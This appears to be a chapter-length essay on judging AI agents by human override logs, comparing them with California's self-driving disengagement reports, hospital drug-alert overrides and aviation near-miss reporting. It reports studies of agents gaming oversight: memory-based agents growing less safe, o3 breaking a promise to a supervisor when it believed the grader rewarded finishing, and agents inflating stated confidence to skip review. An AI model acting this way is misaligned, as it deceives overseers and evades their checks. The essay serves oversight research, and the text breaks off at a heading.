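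OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and the company found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made it worse. But approvals in an override log have the same weakness as a thumbs-up, since they record what someone accepted at the time. It makes sense to test an agent trained on approvals against something reviewers didn't produce, such as the results of a random audit.

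### One highly rated refund

An agent can learn from feedback without any change to its model by storing notes about past tasks and rereading the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) simulated a customer-service agent that learned this way over 100 rounds, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with high ratings and applied this lesson to later customers.

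Ten requests are too few to measure the change precisely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs. Training usually takes many examples to change a model's behaviour, whereas a single note can affect every case for which the agent retrieves it.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. On average, the models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases with these histories, and in none when they had no memory. The researchers wrote the histories to induce unsafe choices, so the figure shows how easily a bad memory can mislead an agent, not how often this happens in actual use.

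In a separate experiment, a coding agent accumulated notes from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With these notes, it refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests why notes about fixing bugs could have this surprising effect. Seven models received experience only from harmless tasks, and all seven became less safe on three sets of tests. On harmful requests to an agent using a web browser, for example, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. Longer prompts alone did not cause the increase. In another version of the experiment, experience raised GPT-4o's rate to 51%, but extra instructions of the same length raised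 it only to 38%.

The notes describe how to finish a task but almost never when to stop, so they seem to push the agent towards acting. Retrieving more of them made the agent less safe, even though each one was harmless. An override log could supply the missing examples, because every denial is a case in which someone decided the agent shouldn't act. A company loses these examples if it stores only its agent's successes.

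### Does training teach models to please the grader?

If a reviewer's approval is the reward, an agent may learn to do good work or to do whatever the reviewer approves. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the reviewer approves only good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two cases by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training.

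Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. If both copies follow the developers' preference, the model is trying to do what its makers want. If both follow the grader's, the model is what the researchers call reward-seeking.

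As a check, the researchers first trained each model to please either the grader, the users or the developers, and the method mostly identified the right target. It failed for the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. They think this model had learned its preference less well than the others.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their choices between users and developers changed comparatively little, so the later models hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone. The shift toward the grader was strong on some tests and uncertain on others.

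In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's perceived preference rose from 33 points to 86. Kimi K2.5's shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

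This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency to please a grader. It comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The grader was a program, so the study doesn't show that training on reviewers' decisions would have the same effect. But the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on whether a program or a person gives the reward, because a model that can predict its grader will score well whether or not doing the task is its goal.

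The refund company could look for this by auditing proposals just below and just above its $100 limit, before and after training. If wrongful proposals became more common only among the small refunds that nobody reviews, the agent might be behaving well mainly when its proposals are reviewed.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Developers have fixed some of these faults quickly once they could see them. Cursor changed how it scored broken calls and questions, and OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day of starting the full rollback. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. Neither company's account gives figures for how well these changes prevent similar faults.

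Shao and colleagues tested agents with memory, telling them to treat stored notes as references and to decide each case independently.

| Measure | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Unsafe choices after misleading histories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The instruction is easy to add and worth using, but on both measures it recovered only a little over a quarter of the lost safety. Shao and colleagues also tried extra safety training on a model that had trained itself on its own data. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

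In experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, storing refusals as well as successes reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents also refused more harmless requests. A company that adds denials to its agent's memory should therefore test it on ordinary requests too. Storing the reason for each denial would also help, so that an agent that remembers a refused deletion doesn't avoid all deletions.

Højmark and colleagues offer a way to measure reward-seeking but no tested way to fix it. They doubt that more varied training would be enough, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intend. One existing technique, inoculation prompting, makes the training instructions match what the grader rewards, so the model doesn't learn to act against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have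 undesirable effects in new situations.

Less is known about how to repair an agent after it has learned something harmful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed hundreds of papers and found little evidence on whether a repair also removes what the agent derived from a bad memory, or whether the repair lasts once the agent resumes learning. Deleting the highly rated refund from the customer-service agent's memory would not be enough if the agent had already turned it into a general rule or passed it to another agent. Restoring the whole memory from round 50 would be safer, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned since then, and any other agent that had copied the rule would need its memory restored too.

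## When the override rate becomes a target

A company that has repaired its agent needs to know whether the repair worked. Because overrides are easy to count, it may set a goal such as halving them by the end of the year. But a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Override counts are especially vulnerable because there are several ways to lower them without improving the agent.

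### Four ways to halve the count

The number of overrides, O, is

O = N e [ps + (1 − p)f]

N is the number of actions the agent attempts, and e is the share that a person reviews or watches. The part in brackets is the denial rate from earlier, which depends on the share of bad actions (p), the catch rate (s) and the false-denial rate (f).

Suppose the refund company investigates its 60 denials and finds that 40 were right. With the 10 wrongful refunds that reviewers missed, that makes 50 wrongful claims among the 2,000 they saw. So p is 2.5%, s is 80% and f is about 1%. The next month, denials fall to 30. The table shows four possible reasons. Its last column includes wrongful refunds that the company paid because it had stopped reviewing them.

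| What changed | Claims reviewed | Wrongful claims among them | Caught | Honest claims refused | Denials | Wrongful refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first month) | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| The agent improved | 2,000 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| The agent got easier claims | 2,000 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| Reviewers tired | 2,000 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| The company halved its reviews | 1,000 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

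In the last two rows, the company meets its goal and pays three times as many wrongful refunds. The rows for a better agent and for easier claims are identical, so no one could tell from these totals which change had occurred. If the company had moved disputed claims to another department, the losses would have moved to that department too.

A rise in the override rate can be a good sign. If the tired reviewers recover, denials double from 30 to 60 while wrongful refunds fall from 30 to 10. A manager whose bonus depends on reducing denials would lose it despite the drop in wrongful refunds.

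Using the override rate instead of the count helps only with the last row, where 30 denials out of 1,000 reviews is still 3%. It also lets the company cheat by sending reviewers another 2,000 requests that nobody would refuse, which halves the rate to 1.5% with the same 60 denials. The agent can also lower the count, as Composer did when it learned to ask questions instead of making edits that users might reject.

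### California's disengagement reports

California published a count of this kind for more than a decade. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, which are mostly cases where a safety driver takes over from the car.

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology is detected or when safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate manual control. For driverless cars, the second condition is that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires switching it off. Each year, companies reported the type of road, who or what started each disengagement, its cause in plain language, and the miles each car drove autonomously each month. According to the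 California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports left out simulations, private roads, other states and cars in commercial service.

The second condition requires a judgement about something nobody saw, such as what a car would have done near a cyclist if the driver hadn't taken over. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other motorists. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the disengagement statistic messy because different teams reported different things. Some companies may also have replayed takeovers in simulation and left out those that turned out to be unnecessary. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed counting takeovers regardless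 of what a later simulation showed, which suggests that the department thought some were missing from the reports.

The definition of a disengagement could easily affect the reported rate more than the quality of the car does. Suppose drivers take control 100 times in 100,000 miles. Sixty of these takeovers are for caution or courtesy, and another 30 seem necessary until a simulation shows that the car would have coped. A company that counts all 100 reports 1,000 miles per disengagement. If it leaves out the first 60, the figure is 2,500, and if it also leaves out the other 30, it is 10,000.

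The DMV repeatedly said that it did not intend the reports for comparing companies, but people still used the figures to rank them. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in 2019 Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple about 118. Crowe (2021) named the apparent winners in the headline, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

Waymo's lead over Cruise in 2019 means very little, because Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco while Waymo also drove in suburbs. A car that needs help every 5,000 miles in a city and every 50,000 on a motorway would score 5,000 if its company tested it only in the city. Moving half the miles to the motorway would raise the score to about 9,100 with the same software. Tesla had no disengagements that year, but it drove only 12 autonomous miles, so its record is statistically compatible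 with needing help every four miles.

Companies objected to the metric, though not always consistently. In early 2019 Waymo reported on its blog that its miles per disengagement had improved from 5,600 to 11,000, but in 2020 it said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's technology chief, argued that the metric pushed companies to hold tests and demonstrations in easier places. Chris Urmson, who ran Aurora, said that safety drivers would feel pressure and hesitate to switch on the autonomous mode. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* raises the worse possibility that companies would take risks on the road to improve their numbers.

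These arguments are plausible, but the companies also had an interest in discrediting a public score. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because companies weren't adequately explaining each disengagement. The explanations had some value apart from any ranking, because U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used them to build a first classification of what causes disengagements.

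### Why California replaced them

In April 2025 the DMV proposed to keep the reports and make them stricter. Companies would have had to report every month, in standard categories, and count any takeover that the driver thought appropriate. Carmakers objected. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) had already questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025) disagreed with the carmakers and asked for disengagement rates alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and stranded vehicles.

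By December 2025 the California DMV had changed its mind (*Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, 2025), and the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 dropped disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) accepts the industry's argument that drivers often disengage for routine reasons that have little to do with safety.

However, the DMV's description of the old rule doesn't match the rule's text. Its final statement says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. The description fits the abandoned 2025 proposal much better. Some companies may well have reported routine takeovers anyway, but in that case the fault was partly in how they applied the rule, and the DMV could have clarified the definition and enforced it.

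California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead:

- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
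- **Hard braking during tests.** The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
- **Miles and crashes.** Companies report the distance driven, and send the state crash reports in the federal format.

The DMV gave companies 120 days to start the first three reports and the mileage report. Police can also issue notices when a car breaks traffic law, and the company must pass these on to the DMV.

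The new reports fill some serious gaps. The department had previously learned of stranded cars only through social media and the news, and cars in commercial service had no disengagements to report. But the state no longer learns about takeovers in which nothing malfunctioned. Suppose a car pulls out too close to a cyclist and the safety driver stops it in time, preventing a crash that would have revealed the problem. If the company decides that the software was working as designed, and the braking wasn't hard enough to count, no report will mention the incident.

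The new definitions also leave room for judgement. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, called the term for system failures "entirely subjective" and possibly worse than "disengagement". It pointed out that a car could wait up to half an hour for remote advice without its company treating it as immobilised. It also expected almost no reports of hard braking from San Francisco, because the rules only cover streets with limits of 35 mph or more, and hardly any there qualify apart from freeways. The April 2025 proposal had no speed-limit cut-off. Dropping the disengagement ranking was sensible, but it would have been better to keep the descriptions of takeovers that drivers considered necessary.

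### When stated confidence decides approval

An agent can also affect its override count by influencing which actions people review. Hedwig, for instance, uses the model's confidence to help decide whether to ask a developer. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows why an agent may gain by misreporting that confidence.

In their model, an agent chooses an action and reports r, its confidence that the action will succeed. The agent knows the true chance of success, t, but the person overseeing it doesn't. The action goes ahead without review if r reaches a threshold. Training penalises the agent by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score, and if nothing else is at stake, the agent does best on average by reporting t. But the agent also earns a reward when its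 action goes ahead. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the report, its average payoff is

−C(r − t)², plus A if r reaches the threshold

C is the weight on accuracy and A is the reward for going ahead. If t is below the threshold, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever A is greater than C times the squared distance from t to the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 90%, C is 1 and A is 0.1. If an agent has a 70% chance of success, claiming 90% incurs a penalty of 0.04 but gains 0.1, so the agent exaggerates. At 50%, the penalty would be 0.16, which is more than the gain, so the agent reports its true chance. The agent claims exactly 90% for every action with a true chance between about 58% and 90%.

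The company can allow for this exaggeration if the reward, A, is small enough. If A is 0.0025, an agent will exaggerate by at most five percentage points, so a threshold of 95% lets through only actions with at least a 90% chance of success. If A is 0.1, no threshold works, because an agent with a 70% chance of success will claim to be certain if the company requires it.

The trilemma is that an agent can't always be helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. A helpful agent chooses the best action, a calibrated agent reports each action's true chance of success, and an autonomous agent never has to wait for approval. The proof assumes that for some tasks even the best action's chance of success is below the threshold for automatic approval. On those tasks, an agent that is both helpful and calibrated chooses the best action and reports its true chance, so it has to wait for approval.

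An agent can manage any two of the three by asking permission when unsure, exaggerating, or choosing a safer but less useful action, if one exists. It is close to common sense that an agent cannot manage all three, since a threshold exists to stop some actions. The more useful result is how small a reward for autonomy can make exaggeration worthwhile.

Ordinary calibration checks can miss the problem. If half an agent's actions have a 99% chance of success and half have an 85% chance, it can report 92% for all of them. Its actions will succeed 92% of the time, so it will look calibrated, but every action will clear a 90% threshold, including the half that should have gone to a person. Exaggeration is also slow to detect. According to a bound in the paper, about 600 similar tasks are enough to detect a 10-point exaggeration with a 5% chance of error, but a one-point exaggeration could take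 60,000.

Lovén and colleagues argue that training that rewards both accuracy and autonomy can produce the same behaviour even if the agent isn't scheming. They tested five predictions in 540 configurations of an experiment that selects the best of several answers from a language model. The results supported all five and were similar for two other families of models. How much this matters for a particular agent depends on whether its training rewards going ahead, which seems likely if the agent gets no reward for actions that people block.

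They propose two remedies. The company can enforce a commitment to hand over tasks below the threshold, or a separate critic with no stake in approval can report the confidence. Both remedies leave some actions for people to decide or block. The critic needs to know as much as the agent does, because even small errors near the threshold let some wrong actions through.

### Better measures and how to game them

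Four other measures are harder to improve without improving the work, although people can game each of them.

**Wrongful actions in a random audit** come closest to what the refund company cares about, because they include mistakes that reviewers missed or never saw. The easiest way to cheat is to leave wrongful refunds out of the audit. If an audit of 800 refunds would find 10 wrongful ones, a team that can exclude 40 files as incomplete could exclude all 10 and report none. The company should have someone outside the team draw the sample after the refunds go out, and show the result with every missing file counted as wrongful. An agent could also lower the rate by splitting its work into many harmless actions, so it makes sense to report losses per customer as well as errors per action.

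**The catch rate on planted tests** measures the reviewers and doesn't directly measure the agent. A reviewer can score 100% by refusing everything, so the tests need to include good actions as well as bad ones. The people who write the tests can also raise the score by making them easier. If reviewers catch 95% of obvious mistakes and 20% of subtle ones, an even mixture gives a score of 57.5%. With nine obvious tests for every subtle one, the score rises to 87.5%. The company should keep the proportions fixed and choose test writers who don't benefit from a high score.

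Measuring **harm by severity** stops a hundred clumsy emails from outweighing one deleted database. But if the company reports only incidents graded 7 or above, a slightly lenient grader can remove all the 7s from the report. A filter can also exclude a whole setting where pedestrians are at risk, as California's 35 mph cut-off does. Publishing the number of incidents at every grade helps, as does having a second person grade a sample without seeing the first grade. Severe harm is rare, so the company should also grade near misses by the harm they could plausibly have caused.

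**Rates on a fixed mix of cases** show whether the overall rate fell because the work got easier. Say 1% of an agent's proposals on routine claims are wrongful and 9% on disputed claims. With 1,000 of each, the overall rate is 5%. If the agent then handles 1,800 routine claims and 200 disputed ones, the rate falls to 1.8%, although the agent is no better at either. Weighting the two types equally in both periods gives 5% each time. The team could still relabel difficult claims as routine, or give the agent only the simplest disputed claims. The company should set the labels before the agent starts work, using information the team can't edit. If it uses a fixed set of test cases instead, it needs to replace some regularly because developers may train on them. SFMTA's request for mileage by county and large city would have allowed a similar adjustment for self-driving cars.

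The refund company could use three of these measures to tell the four explanations for its fall in denials apart.

| Reason denials fell | Wrongful refunds paid, from audits | Catch rate on planted tests | Wrongful proposals on a fixed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent | Fall | Same | Fall |
| Easier claims | Fall | Same | Same |
| Tired reviewers | Rise | Fall | Same |
| Fewer reviews | Rise | Same | Same |

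Real changes often happen together, and small samples may hide them. If the company has to make one measure its goal, the audit is probably the best choice, with losses weighted by severity. It should use the other two mainly to find out why the audit result changed.

### Keeping the override rate as an alarm

The raw override rate is still useful because it is available immediately, while an audit may take weeks. The refund company normally sees about two denials a day. If denials occur independently, eight or more in one day would happen by chance only about once every two and a half years. If this happens the day after a software update, the company should pause the update and read the denied cases, as a hospital might check a drug alert that doctors suddenly started dismissing.

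A sudden fall deserves the same attention. The chance of three days in a row with no denials is about 1 in 400, and the cause could be a broken escalation rule or a reviewer who has started approving everything. To find the cause quickly, the company should show the number of actions attempted and the share reviewed beside the override rate, and mark the dates of changes to the rules, the model or the reviewing team.

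When the override rate is used as an alarm, it should prompt questions, not determine anyone's bonus. The DMV described this use in its 2025 proposal, when it still planned to keep disengagement reports as a basis for discussing problems and repairs with companies. The rate works as an alarm only while reviewers can raise it without being blamed, because reviewers who expect trouble for each denial will issue fewer denials.

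## Investigating overrides as incidents

When denials jump at the refund company, someone has to read the cases to find out why. Hospitals and airlines have done this kind of work for decades. Their investigators choose a case, reconstruct what the people involved saw and did, trace the decision to its causes, change something, and check whether the change worked. Although every override has the same weight in a count, an investigator may spend a whole day on one because a single case can reveal a broken rule.

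A single case can't show how common a problem is, and people tend to pick dramatic cases. It makes sense to investigate the overrides that could have done the most harm and a few chosen at random, since dull cases may share a cause that nobody would otherwise look for.

### Warnings that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn, for example, that two drugs interact dangerously. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. The closest equivalent in an agent's log is a person allowing an action that a rule had blocked.

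Doctors override most drug interaction warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, estimates the override rate at 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 95%. A newer meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), estimates it at 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

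These rates could mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that most of the warnings are bad. To find out which, researchers read the patients' records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies and describes the usual procedure. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier research. Reviewers then check each override against the criteria and the patient's chart, and discuss the cases they disagree on.

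One of the largest of these studies covered about two million outpatient medication orders, which set off 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 52.6%. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. Both rates varied widely between types of alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
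| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85.0% | 57% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but the allergy alerts were mostly a nuisance, while nearly nine in ten overrides of the kidney alerts were mistakes. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would treat the two alike, perhaps by switching both off.

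Reviewers usually agree about which overrides are appropriate. They scored between 0.79 and 0.97 on kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) also studied drug-interaction alerts in outpatient care from 2009 to 2011, and doctors again overrode 60.2% of them. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table, even though their sample came from the 62 doctors with the highest override rates. The criteria probably explain much of the gap. Slight and colleagues judged the drug combination first and checked separately whether the doctor had followed through. Requiring both would have lowered the share to 43%. An organisation that investigates its own overrides should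 therefore publish its criteria along with its results.

Most of these studies also look only at overrides, so they miss cases where doctors followed a bad alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers examined 200 overridden and 182 accepted alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override, and found only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. At least 154 of the accepted alerts were therefore irrelevant, although a log would record them all as the doctor agreeing with the alert.

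### Do bad overrides harm patients?

Poly and colleagues found five studies that compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five showed more harm after inappropriate ones. In six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, for example, there were 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who judged the harm didn't know how their colleagues had classified the overrides, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness.

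But the reviewers considered only four of the 56 events definitely caused by the drug. Many of the others were changes in the heart's electrical activity, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm but often don't. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of intensive care, drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified only seven adverse events. These too were more likely after mistaken overrides.

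This is decent evidence that overriding a good alert is risky. It is much less certain that patients are better off because hospitals have these alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of research up to the end of 2024, calls their effect on patients unproven, and only five of the 44 studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

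### Checking the stated reason

Many hospitals ask doctors why they are overriding an alert. The answers are useful to an investigator, but they are often unreliable. Slight and colleagues looked at 121 appropriate overrides in which the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended", and found that the monitoring took place in only 43 (35.5%). They set a deadline for each test, such as two weeks for digoxin and three days for methotrexate, and checked the patient's record to see whether it had been met.

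Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different override reasons available across ten sites. Many were promises of future action, and others deferred to another person, who often couldn't see the note. Free-text reasons can be worse. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. They found that 68% of the typed reasons were meaningless characters.

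A company could check promises about its agents in the same way. If a programmer approves a risky change and gives the reason "I'll run the tests afterwards", the log should show within a day or so whether anyone ran them.

Some typed comments are very informative, especially the rude ones. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examines comments that staff at a Boston hospital group left while overriding alerts. When an alert told one doctor to prescribe a beta blocker to a patient who was already taking one, the doctor wrote "you are stupid". The software had missed the patient's carvedilol because it listed the drug under a different class.

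The researchers examined all 120 rules with at least ten comments. They found 62 broken, meaning that the alert had appeared at least once when it shouldn't have under its own logic, and another 13 that left out something important in the patient's record. These 75 rules were more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

They then tested quicker ways to find the faulty rules. Ranking rules by how often people commented did slightly worse than chance, and eight of the top 20 were faulty. When they ranked rules by the share of comments containing angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. A trained classifier found 17, but it took much more work to build. The hospital group now emails every comment to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

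People can comment only on alerts they see. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to detect. If a software update breaks a rule that sends an agent's payments to a reviewer, the only sign in the override log will be fewer payments.

### What hospitals changed

One of the broken rules warned that a patient on digoxin had low potassium or no recent test, but it also triggered when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital group corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule prompted doctors to order blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops. The group excluded the eye drops, but the number of alerts didn't fall significantly. Both corrections were sensible,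 but the group had to measure the alerts afterwards to learn how much each one reduced doctors' workload.

A few causes often account for a large share of overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. When pharmacists reviewed the overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pairing of two types of anticoagulant produced almost half of the alerts. The software checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could presumably flag a patient switching from one anticoagulant to another as taking both.

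Overrides sometimes rise even though the software is working as designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 types of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic and found that 11 of them produced nearly half of the overrides. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for one alert, which warned that a patient wasn't in the right isolation for an infection. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic and no recent change to it.

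The investigators found the explanation through interviews. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The alert was meant for infection-control administrators but now also interrupted bedside nurses, who felt that the task wasn't theirs. Many of the nurses at the site with most of the overrides were also new. The investigators recommended sending the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting anyone. They didn't study the long-term effect on alert fatigue or on patients, so it isn't clear how well the remedy worked.

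Making an alert harder to override can delay treatment that patients need. Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial of a near-complete block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors responded as intended to 57.2% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% of ordinary alerts. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. Measuring compliance alone would not have revealed these delays.

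Switching off alerts that doctors usually override is also difficult. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) interviewed 18 physicians and six pharmacists for *Turning off frequently overridden drug alerts* and found few opportunities to do it safely. The easiest alerts to remove are probably those with little connection to safety. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors and then removed two types of alert, including a notice about "powerful drugs" that required no action.

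Improvements can also disappear when the software changes. The Boston hospital in the intensive care study had spent years tailoring the alerts in its own record system. In May 2015 it moved to a commercial system without those adjustments, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. A company that replaces its agent or its permission software could likewise lose the results of its investigations, unless it keeps each result as a test that the new system must pass.

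### Measuring alert fatigue

People often blame overrides on alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many irrelevant ones, but it is hard to tell whether a hospital has it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

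The remedy depends on why doctors wrongly override alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that doctors who were tired of alerts in general would override all types at similarly high rates. If most of their mistakes involve one type, they may have misjudged how serious it is, and the hospital should explain the danger more clearly. Showing that alert less often could do harm.

One proposal is to measure fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes such as seasonal workload. This is a much better measure than the override rate, because a doctor who correctly dismisses a hundred bad alerts isn't showing fatigue. But nobody has tested the proposal yet. It would also miss people who were already exhausted when the baseline began, and a hospital would have to keep paying experts to judge responses.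 Companies that use agents could make this easier by regularly planting tests.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

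Partly in response, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can describe anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, and its analysts remove identifying details before they share a report.

FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to penalise the people who file them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually still avoid a penalty. This doesn't cover deliberate violations, and the FAA can still record the violation. But the rules do cover the honest mistakes that people would otherwise hide.

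People choose whether to file a report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often things go wrong. Suppose an airline has 400 near misses in a year and staff report 5% of them, or 20. The next year it has 200, but a campaign persuades staff to report 20%, or 40. Reports have doubled while near misses have halved. At best, the reports give a minimum number of events.

The refund company could use a similar channel, because few near misses are recognisable in its override log. The log shows an ordinary denial if a reviewer notices a duplicate refund just before approving it, and an approval if the reviewer misses it and a colleague in accounts happens to stop the payment. People are more likely to report such cases to someone who doesn't decide their pay.

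### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

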